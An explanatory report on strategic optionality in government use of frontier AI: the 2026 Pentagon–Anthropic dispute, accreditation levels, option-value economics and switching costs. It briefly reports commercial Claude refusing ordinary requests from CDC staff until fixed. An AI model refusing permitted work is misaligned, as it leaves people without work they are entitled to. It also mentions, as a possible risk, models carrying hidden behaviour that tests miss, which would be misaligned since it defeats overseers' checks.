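# Keeping strategic options open in national AI development and government access to frontier labs

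## Why governments buy advanced AI from a few private companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few of them, nearly all private, and a government that wants such a model for defence, intelligence or office work usually buys or rents it from one of them. A state that relies on one or two suppliers may lose some of its strategic optionality, which is the ability to choose among several courses of action later, when circumstances have changed and it knows more.

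The United States is the best-documented case. In 2026 its Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, and the lawsuits that followed made emails, contract terms and technical testimony public. Much of what outsiders know about how a commercial model reaches a military user comes from those court records.

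### What a lab makes

The main product is the large language model, a program that responds to what a user types and can also write code or operate other software. Its maker trains it on a very large amount of text and other data. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the opening filing in one of the lawsuits, a model generates its responses by sampling from a probability distribution. The same question can therefore get different answers, and any of them may be wrong.

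Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models instead. Customers pay to send requests to machines run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, after which others can run the model without the developer's consent.

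In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a model called Kimi K3, then stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights by the end of the month. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that this would let other organisations host and modify the model themselves. An organisation with the weights could run the model on its own chips without waiting for Moonshot to accept new subscribers.

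### Who leads in December 2026

Three American companies make the strongest models on the market, and their ranking depends on the test. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the index that Raschka (2026) used to compare models over time in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On research group Epoch AI's index, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places. However, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the group's own work tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. They called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but overrated.

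The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail closed models by some months. Raschka measured the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. By that measure, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind in early December. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that will not use Chinese weights falls roughly another three months behind.

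The gap also varies by subject. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter to defence ministries. All these figures compare only published models. Raschka points out that labs may reach a given score privately well before they release anything. If so, the gap to their unreleased models is longer.

### Why ministries do not train their own

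A lab spreads the cost of training a frontier model over a very large number of paying customers. A defence ministry that trained its own would bear the whole cost, though the richest could probably afford it. It would have to compete with the labs and cloud companies for huge quantities of specialised chips, and would then need more chips to run the finished model. It would also need scarce researchers, whom the labs pay far more than a civil service can.

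Buying AI looks cheap compared with running a frontier lab. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, a small fraction of what a frontier lab spends in a year.

Keeping pace with the labs may be the harder problem. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 reached its score in early June 2026, Fable 5.1 beat it around the start of September, and Fable 5.2 had passed both by December. A ministry that finished its own model a year behind the labs would have a worse model than the open-weight ones it could have downloaded for free.

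In the opinion piece *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) trace the US government's dependence on private technology companies to a shift that began by the end of the 1970s, when the government increasingly outsourced technology development and let its own capacity to produce weapons and maintain systems decline. They want the government to rebuild some of that capacity, especially in the data systems that feed military AI, but they do not propose a full break from commercial technology.

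### From the lab to the analyst's screen

Several other organisations stand between a lab and a military user, and each can change or stop different things. Claude, Anthropic's model family, is the best-documented example.

During training, the developer decides nearly everything about how a model will behave, including which data it learns from, which requests it declines, and how it handles doubtful cases. After training, the model is fixed. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described deployed Claude models as static. Nobody can patch them like ordinary software, so to improve one, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces it completely.

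Next, the maker adapts the model for government. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced versions that refuse less when working with classified material, and that are better at handling languages and dialects important to national security and at interpreting complex cybersecurity data. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. The commercial version also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see these scores, and they cannot affect the model's behaviour.

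The model then goes to a hosting company. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analytics contractor, announced that they would bring Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies on Amazon Web Services' cloud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic has handed a model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed model, or read what users type. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had written that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The court found that by August the government had backed away from that argument and had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence.

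In this arrangement, the maker cannot switch off the installed copy, but it can decline to supply the next model. Leading models come out only months apart, so an installed copy soon falls behind. An agency that rents the ordinary commercial service is more exposed, because whoever runs the servers can withdraw or replace the model at any time.

The cloud company has a different kind of power, because it keeps the machines running. The Pentagon's rules try to limit that power. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the department's security requirements, and its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) tells programme managers to keep sole control of the encryption keys for stored data. They can then make that data permanently unreadable without needing the company's cooperation.

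Before anyone may use the model, the government must grant several approvals, and only the government can refuse them. The cloud service needs a provisional authorization, which confirms that it meets the requirements for a given kind of data. Each military system built on that service needs an authority to operate from an official who accepts the remaining risk. The company needs a clearance for secret work, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting. The cloud providers and the Pentagon also put each new Claude model through security testing and evaluation, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises.

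The kind of data sets the bar, and the Pentagon sorts it by Impact Level. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control. The levels that matter for military AI are higher:

| Impact Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but subject to limits on who may see it |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems |
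| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| 7 | A semi-official label for the most highly classified systems |

DISA defines the levels up to 6, and other rules cover missions above Secret. The description of Level 7 comes from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

Level 6 is harder to meet because the model must run in a government-only cloud that either stands alone or connects to Secret networks. Few suppliers had done this by early 2026. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude had until recently been the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for Levels 6 and 7.

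Most users reach the model only through software from an integrator, a contractor that combines many data sources and programs into one product. For Claude, the integrator was Palantir, whose Maven Smart System gives commanders and analysts a shared map of the battlefield. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a layer in Palantir's software that Maven uses to access language models. The integrator decides which data the model receives and which tools it can use. In principle, the integrator can also switch to another company's model while keeping the same interface, if the government has approved that model for the network.

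The end user is the analyst. NDTV's *US military could use AI chatbots for war planning* describes a Palantir demonstration in which the software flags unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images and the analyst questions a chatbot about it. A vendor's demonstration doesn't prove that analysts work this way every day. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in March 2026 that the military used Claude much like a chatbot, on top of existing software and not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. The analyst's own chain of command can also refuse a model. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps colonel, citing department guidance, said that same month that the Marines would not use Claude within Maven.

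### What militaries use the models for

Targeting is the use that has drawn the most attention. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It is hard to say how much of this was due to a language model. Maven's image-recognition programs, which find vehicles and buildings in video, are older and do a different job. CSIS cites one anonymous intelligence official's estimate that language models produced a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps the other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could be right, since Maven may be able to run without Claude and still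 save its users a lot of time with it.

Other uses are closer to office work. Before the United States can share intelligence with an ally, officials must check it against disclosure rules. This process is notoriously slow, and Maven includes a library of the rules powered by a language model. In cyber operations, Anthropic says Claude's defence applications include searching for software vulnerabilities and complex programming for both attack and defence.

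### Usage policies and "any lawful use"

The contract also includes a usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the supplier's model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's use of Claude in January 2026 was looser than the civilian version, allowing uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which uses weapons that can kill without human oversight. Anthropic can neither see nor block what happens on a classified network, so it had only the customer's promise to comply.

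An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's own restrictions and lets the government use the model for any purpose the law permits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's procurement office to add such language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. The clause's effect depends heavily on what counts as law. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. However, the department can rewrite that policy by itself.

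The Pentagon holds that military decisions belong to the President and the officials he appoints, and that no vendor should be able to veto them. Anthropic said it accepted that the department makes military decisions, and agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not foresee what AI makes possible. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on national security grounds, and the litigation was still going on in November 2026.

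## What strategic optionality means

Strategic optionality is a state's ability to choose among several workable courses of action later. Anyone who claims that a state has it should be able to say who holds the option, what it covers, when it runs out and what must be given up to have it.

It matters who holds an option. The Pentagon decides whether to keep running its classified copy of Claude, but Anthropic decides whether to supply the next model, so simply saying that the United States "has" Claude would be misleading.

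Like a financial option, a strategic option costs money to hold and more to use. The state pays to keep the choice open, for instance by keeping another lab's model tested and approved for a secret network. If it then changes supplier, it also bears the switching cost, which is the money, time and capability lost in the move. The option may expire on a date set in a contract or because the technology has changed, for instance when an installed model falls too far behind newer ones.

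A complete statement of an option might be, with invented numbers, that until the end of 2028 the defence secretary can move targeting software from one lab's model to another's within 30 days, for $20 million a year in upkeep and $50 million for the move. If the second lab still needs a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months, the secretary cannot make the move in 30 days and does not yet have this option.

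### How it differs from similar ideas

Redundancy means having a spare of the same thing. A second government data centre running the same Claude model would protect the military against a fire at the first. It would not help if Anthropic declined to supply the next version, because both copies would become outdated.

Flexibility is a property of equipment or organisations. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) contrasts the F-22 fighter, built for a narrow mission, with the B-52 bomber, essentially a flying box that has flown missions its designers could not have imagined. A flexible aircraft gives its owner more choices, but the owner can still lose those choices, for example if the only maker of a vital part stops producing it.

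A self-sufficient state may still have few options. The United States builds its own M-1 tank, but Danzig points out that the tank is too heavy for most bridges in the developing world. A state can also have options that rely on equipment it doesn't own. For example, the US military can call on civilian aircraft through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet.

Hedging limits the damage from a particular bad outcome. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine is a hedge against smallpox. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a broader approach. According to Danzig, its programme could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. A government with that capacity can wait until it knows the disease before choosing a vaccine.

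Delay alone brings no useful knowledge. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of US deaths in Iraq between mid-2005 and early 2008. The main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on a request for mine-resistant vehicles until late 2007. Danzig cites a study that attributes the delay mainly to resistance within the armed services, whose leaders hoped such wars would be short-lived. However, he favours delaying some decisions, such as the choice of software for a new weapon, until planners know what is available and how troops will use it.

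### What waiting is worth

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version, which has two periods. Development is irreversible, and by the start of the second period the decision maker learns what each choice is worth. Preserving the land in the first period leaves both choices open in the second, while developing it settles the decision for both periods.

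In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result, using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to a government considering binding itself to a single plan for military AI. The plan is equally likely to be worth 100 or minus 40. If the government waits a year, it will learn which and can drop a bad plan, but waiting lowers the payoff by 10 either way.

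| | Plan turns out good | Plan turns out bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind now | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 100 − 10 = 90 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 40 |

Waiting is worth 10 more than binding now. If delay did not reduce its value, waiting would be worth 50 on average, 20 more than binding now, so the government should accept a reduction of at most 20. If delay reduced the value by 25, waiting would be worth only 25, and the government should bind itself at once.

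Option value is the expected gain from being able to decide later instead of being bound now. Arrow and Fisher's version leaves out the cost of the delay. For this example, it is:

Option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

B is what the plan turns out to be worth, and E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is 50, the average result of choosing after learning the truth. The second is 30, the result of choosing on the average alone. Fisher shows that the difference can never be negative. He also stresses that the difference depends on learning. If the government learned nothing during the year, both terms would be 30 and waiting would only waste 10. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, accordingly lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

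The value of waiting, 20, comes entirely from avoiding a 50 per cent chance of losing 40. It would still be 20 if the good outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 100, though a year's delay would probably sacrifice more value.

*The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) explains a similar theory for business investment. In the basic model, a firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The usual rule is to build if the expected return exceeds the cost, but this treats the decision as now or never. A firm that can wait holds something like a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a set price. Building uses up that option, so the expected return has to cover both the cost of the factory and the value of the option.

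Fisher argues that the two theories are formally equivalent, but they give different numbers for the waiting example. Arrow and Fisher's measure is 20. Dixit and Pindyck's is 10, the difference between the best choice when waiting is allowed (40, after subtracting the cost of delay) and the best now-or-never choice (30). If the delay cost 25, Arrow and Fisher's measure would still be 20, but Dixit and Pindyck's would be zero. A ministry deciding whether to wait should use Dixit and Pindyck's measure.

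Neither theory implies that waiting is always best. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that an irreversible action can still be right if its benefits are large enough. They also consider cases where acting is the only way to get the information. An oil company may have to drill a test well to find out whether the seabed holds oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling now. Defence ministries are often in this position with AI, because they learn much of what a model is good for by using it. A ministry may learn more from a small trial than from a year of waiting, while committing itself to far less than it would with a full rollout.

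A race with a rival makes waiting riskier. Suppose a rival might seize the opportunity during the year and make the plan worthless, and that committing now would prevent this. If the chance of this happening is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 30, the same as committing now. If the chance is higher, the government should commit now.

*Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) models a race between two investors in which the first to move has an advantage. An investor with no rival requires a return that rises without limit as uncertainty grows. In a race where the two invest at different times, the leader invests as soon as leading is worth as much as following, instead of waiting for the best moment, and uncertainty can raise the return it requires only up to a ceiling. More uncertainty can even make the leader invest earlier, partly because the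 follower then waits longer, which gives the leader more time alone in the market.

Whether this applies to military AI depends on the decision. A state can usually take six months to choose between two labs' models and still buy either, whatever its rivals have bought, but if it waits that long to order scarce chips, other buyers may already have them.

### Planning when nobody knows the odds

Defence planners rarely know the odds as exactly as the waiting example assumes. Davis (2012) reviews two decades of work at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that advises the Pentagon. Under what Davis calls deep uncertainty, planners cannot be confident about how the world works in their area of study, how likely each outcome is, or how to value it. Davis recommends testing strategies against a very wide range of cases. A strategy that does acceptably in most of them is better than one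 that does slightly better in the expected case and badly elsewhere.

We can also test the waiting example by varying the chance of a good outcome while keeping the payoffs and the loss of 10 from delay fixed. Binding now is best only if that chance is above 75 per cent. Below 10 per cent, the government should drop the plan without waiting. In between, waiting is best. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 30 or 60 per cent can therefore still agree to wait.

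Davis wants strategies to be flexible enough to take on new missions, adaptive to new circumstances, and robust against shocks. An early form of his approach, in *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty* (Davis 1989), combined a core strategy with one for shaping the environment and another for hedging. Later RAND work added planned changes of course, triggered by signals chosen in advance.

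A RAND study of climate policy shows that an adaptable strategy can start with firm action. Researchers compared an all-out programme to cut emissions with a "safety-valve" strategy that began the same way but slowed down if costs ran too high. The safety-valve strategy gave reasonable results across almost all of the range they tested, while the all-out programme did well in only a small part of it.

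Keeping options open also takes money from other uses. Davis (2007), in *Rethinking Defense Planning*, treats defence planning as managing a portfolio within a limited budget, and urges Congress to distinguish paying for hedges from taking hasty, irreversible actions. Some options are not worth their price. A RAND study of the Joint Strike Fighter found that competition would have to save 30 per cent to pay for itself. Because technology was changing so fast, it was also not obviously worthwhile to pay for the ability to change contractors later for an aircraft designed years earlier.

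AI models go out of date much faster than fighter aircraft, so a right to switch to one named model would soon lose most of its value. The right should keep more of its value if it covers whatever model the second lab currently offers.

### The argument of "Radical Optionality"

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock (2026), of the research organisation the Institute for Law & AI, applied the idea to AI regulation in *Radical Optionality*. They are concerned with a democratic government's ability to regulate AI competently later, if it needs to. This differs from a defence ministry's ability to change suppliers, though both require experts and good information about the models. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, presented the approach in his newsletter, *Import AI 456*, as a third way between regulating and not regulating.

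Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could really arrive within ten years.
2. Its abilities, its benefits and risks, and the best way to handle it are all deeply uncertain.
3. Such a powerful technology, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
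4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build this capacity now while avoiding heavy regulation, a position Bullock (2026) restated in a shorter article in July. Their proposed measures include reporting duties, model testing, whistleblower protection and better hiring. They argue that this preparation deserves "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" and would place a negligible burden on AI companies.

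The essay's argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which it leaves others to defend. If the chance of transformative AI were tiny, governments would still have good reasons to understand the models their armed forces use, but no reason to spend almost without limit.

The second supports waiting only if the uncertainty will shrink before governments have to decide. Winter and Bullock answer this well, because many of their measures are meant to produce information. However, a dangerous capability could appear suddenly, and a government would then have to act knowing little more than it does today.

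The argument for the third assumption is a comparison with nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private individuals should be free to buy. This is a persuasive argument for some oversight, but it doesn't show how much oversight AI needs or whether existing agencies could provide it.

The fourth looks the safest. Winter and Bullock note that private pay for AI experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that the US government and the EU are struggling to fill important posts. More money would help, but a new agency would still need years to build up experience.

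Even if all four assumptions are true, they do not justify near-unlimited spending. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so high that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would still be worth its cost many times over. For example, a $10 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of success would break even if success were worth $200 billion. If the whole transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion, success would have to increase that value by only 0.2 per cent for the programme to break even.

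The first such programme is therefore easy to justify. The twentieth would probably have less left to improve, and it would compete with the other 19 for the same small pool of experts. Political capital is also limited, so a government that uses it to pass one AI law has less for the next. Governments still have to rank the measures, and they can't do that just by knowing that the stakes are huge.

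They may be far from any sensible limit, though. Winter and Bullock report that the UK's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its US counterpart, and they consider even the UK's funding far too little.

Their best evidence for a negligible burden is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. By their account, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The safety tests and security measures described in the email take much more time than sending it, but the extra burden would be small for labs that already do this work.

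Other measures would have greater downsides. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome than reports, and that publishing trade secrets would harm innovation. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the institute's announcement of the essay, also accepts that some safety measures hinder innovation. "Negligible" fairly describes the burden of simple reporting, but "small, if well designed" would be more accurate for the full set of measures.

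### Objections to keeping options open

A state can sometimes gain more by giving up options than by keeping them. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, the US troops in West Berlin were too few to stop a Soviet attack. But an attack would have killed Americans and made it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war, which gave Moscow a reason not to start one. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* notes that the same idea is well established in game theory and the study of business competition, where an irreversible investment can change what rivals do.

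Commitment can also win over partners. A lab might build a version of its model for classified networks only if a ministry promises to buy it for several years. In the waiting example, committing now would be as good as waiting if the promise raised the chance of success from 50 to about 57 per cent.

The usual reply is that a state can commit itself on one matter and stay free on another. For example, it could promise to spend a certain amount on AI for five years without promising all of it to one company. This is often good advice, but a promise to the industry as a whole won't be enough if a lab needs its own guarantee before it will invest.

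Unused options also decay. Trained staff leave, approvals lapse, and software written for a backup model stops working. Laws can go out of date too. Winter and Bullock give the example of a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

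A government can slow this decay by using its options now and then, for example by giving a backup model some real work. It then has to count this upkeep as part of the cost of keeping the options open. In the waiting example, the delay already costs 10, so waiting would be a mistake if upkeep cost more than another 10.

Officials may also abuse powers in the present that they acquired for future use. This risk is why Winter and Bullock don't propose broader emergency powers. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be punishing the company for its position in contract talks by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. The Pentagon's stated security reason was that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation. Winter and Bullock accept that in a real emergency a government might need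 to take the kinds of action they criticise.

They would rely on oversight by elected officials, and on measures that help a government protect people without making it better able to threaten them. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities is a good example of such a measure. Oversight is a weaker safeguard against the misuse of legal powers. Winter and Bullock name Congress and the White House as the overseers of US agencies, but if the White House wanted to misuse a power, only Congress, with help from the courts, would be left to stop it.

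Finally, giving one actor more options can remove safeguards that another values. For example, an "any lawful use" clause gives the Pentagon more choices by removing restrictions that Anthropic regards as safeguards and the Pentagon regards as a private company's veto over military decisions.

The same thing happens between a government and its citizens. An agency that can skip public consultation on new rules can respond faster to a new AI model, but the public loses a chance to object. Winter and Bullock reply that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic steps in a crisis. That is a good reason to prepare early, but an agency can do so and still consult the public on every rule that isn't urgent.

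## How dependence on one supplier removes options

Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. The buyer may still have a legal right to change suppliers, but that right is of little use if using it would take a year or stop important work. Dependence can also do damage when switching costs are low, for instance if the supplier withdraws or the buyer no longer employs anyone who could judge a replacement.

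### Switching costs

Most of the difficulty in switching models comes from what people have built around the old one. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another is simple.

Much of that consists of prompts, the written instructions that users and programs send to a model. People refine prompts by trial and error, and one that works well with Claude may work badly with another model. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to use another model. Pentagon developers also expected to lose the AI agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff who had used Claude to query datasets went back to doing it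 by hand in Excel.

Data formats tie a buyer more closely to the integrator than to the lab. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Engineers have to clean and reformat the data from each source and build a continuous connection to it. A rival integrator would have to redo much of this work, whereas a new language model can usually read the text that the existing software passes to it.

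The effect of staff habits on switching is harder to price. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and experienced users learn which answers to check. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes after moving to a model that makes different ones. Switching therefore causes some extra errors, as well as taking time and money.

A ministry can estimate these costs by listing every system and workflow that uses the supplier's model, then moving one to another model as a trial. It is better to do this before a dispute. On 2 March 2026, three days after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies" and look for alternatives, according to records cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

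### Accreditation time

The government must accredit a model, meaning approve it for use on a particular network, before a buyer can use it there. Until a rival model is accredited, the buyer must keep using the old one or do without, however good the rival is.

In May 2026, Reuters reported that bringing a company onto the military's secret and top-secret networks used to take 18 months or longer (KSL, *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*). Newer AI suppliers said the military had cut this to less than three months since its dispute with Anthropic.

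Forecasts from March now look too pessimistic. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. But on 10 September Emil Michael said that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The three-month figure still needs caution, because it comes from suppliers and may not cover every step. When the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies in May, DefenseScoop (2026) found it unclear whether all of them already had full authorisation for classified networks. The time saved could come from less testing as well as quicker paperwork. If it comes from less testing, the Pentagon has gained more choice of supplier by accepting more risk from each.

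Approval for less sensitive work can be slow too. OpenAI's product joined the Pentagon's list of tools for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The Army is trying to speed up software approvals in general through Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that frontier models will soon help with the security tests.

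A ministry can spot this kind of dependence by counting the approved models on each network and recording how long each approval took. Even an approved model may need further work before anyone can use it. Michael said that while the Pentagon relied on Anthropic, he could not simply turn on a few other models, because integrating them with classified systems takes a lot of work. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* quotes him as saying the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

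### What a second supplier is worth

Switching costs reduce the value of having a choice of supplier. Suppose a ministry uses one of two labs' models. Next year, each model will be worth either 100 or 60 to the ministry, with equal probability and independently of the other. The ministry can switch labs once it sees the results.

| Current lab | Other lab | Chance | Value if the ministry must stay | Value if switching is free |
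|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25% | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 60 | 25% | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 25% | 60 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| **Average** | | | **80** | **90** |

Free switching is worth 10, all of it from the one case in four where the current lab does badly and the other does well. If switching costs s, the ministry gains 40 − s in that case, so the choice is worth:

Gain = 0.25 × (40 − s), for s up to 40

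The gain is 5 when s is 20, and zero when s is 40 or more. A second source is another supplier that can already deliver the same capability or is kept ready to do so. It is worth having only if the gain exceeds the yearly cost of keeping it ready, so at s = 20 a ministry should pay up to 5 a year for one.

Accreditation time is part of s. If approval takes three months, the ministry spends a quarter of the year with the worse model and loses 10 of the possible 40. The choice is then worth 7.5 if there are no other switching costs, but only 2.5 if rebuilding prompts and retraining staff cost another 20. If approval takes 18 months, the better model arrives after the year is over, so the choice is worth nothing that year.

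Spending on readiness can also reduce s. Suppose a ministry pays 3 a year to keep the other lab's model accredited and tested, and this lowers s from 40 to 10. Its gain rises from zero to 7.5, which leaves a net benefit of 4.5 after subtracting the payment. The benefit would be smaller if the two labs tended to do badly in the same years, and zero if their results always matched.

### A supplier that falls behind

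In the calculation, a lab does badly when its model is worth 60 and its rival's is worth 100. Michael had this kind of risk in mind when he said that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of what had happened with Anthropic. He asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had been one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier".

The buyer may not notice, because its staff see only the model they have. The best check is to run the same set of the ministry's own tasks on models from several labs every few months. Public rankings help less, since few are based on tasks like intelligence analysis on a classified network.

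Published comments from military users are a poor substitute for such tests. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. The models had changed in the meantime, and Michael had an interest in showing that the move had gone well.

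A ministry can also fall behind because of how it delivers a model to its staff, and changing labs would not fix that. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer did the work of four hours on government systems. The official said this was because the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let users build agents, connect it to other programs or use it inside their email.

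### Remote changes to a model

When a customer rents access to a model, the company running the servers can replace the model or change its filters, and the customer may lose behaviour it had tested and relied on. For example, a prompt that reliably produced correct summaries in June might produce one that leaves out a key detail in July.

This risk is much smaller for a copy installed on a classified network, because the copy is static and any replacement has to be tested first. Michael's memorandum of March 2026 warned that Claude could "drift", becoming worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but new data doesn't change a copy that is already installed. A new model might still contain biases or hidden behaviour that tests miss. That worry applies to OpenAI's and Google's models too, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box"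 model.

A ministry that holds a model's weights can compare a digital fingerprint of the file with an earlier one to check that nobody has altered them. If it only rents access, it has to look for changes in the model's behaviour instead, for example by sending the same test prompts every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones. It needs to send each prompt many times, because a model's answers vary by chance even when nothing has changed.

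### Hold-up and the size of the contract

Hold-up happens when one party uses the other's dependence to demand better terms after a deal is made. Switching costs make this possible. If two labs' models are equally good but switching would cost a ministry $20 million, its current lab can charge almost $20 million more than the rival before the ministry does better by leaving. The lab could also use this leverage to ask for longer contracts or stricter rules on use.

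*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes an older example involving spare parts. TransDigm, a parts supplier, avoided giving the Pentagon certified cost data for 95 per cent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019, and made $20.8 million in excess profits. US law requires such data on some contracts so that officials can judge a price when there is no competition. But Congress has raised the threshold for requiring the data to $10 million per contract and exempted companies that do not usually work for the military, which could leave the Pentagon with less information about what AI suppliers' work costs.

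The best warning sign of dependence is a supplier offering the ministry worse terms at renewal than it or its rivals offer new customers. Another is a contract that ends before the ministry could install a replacement.

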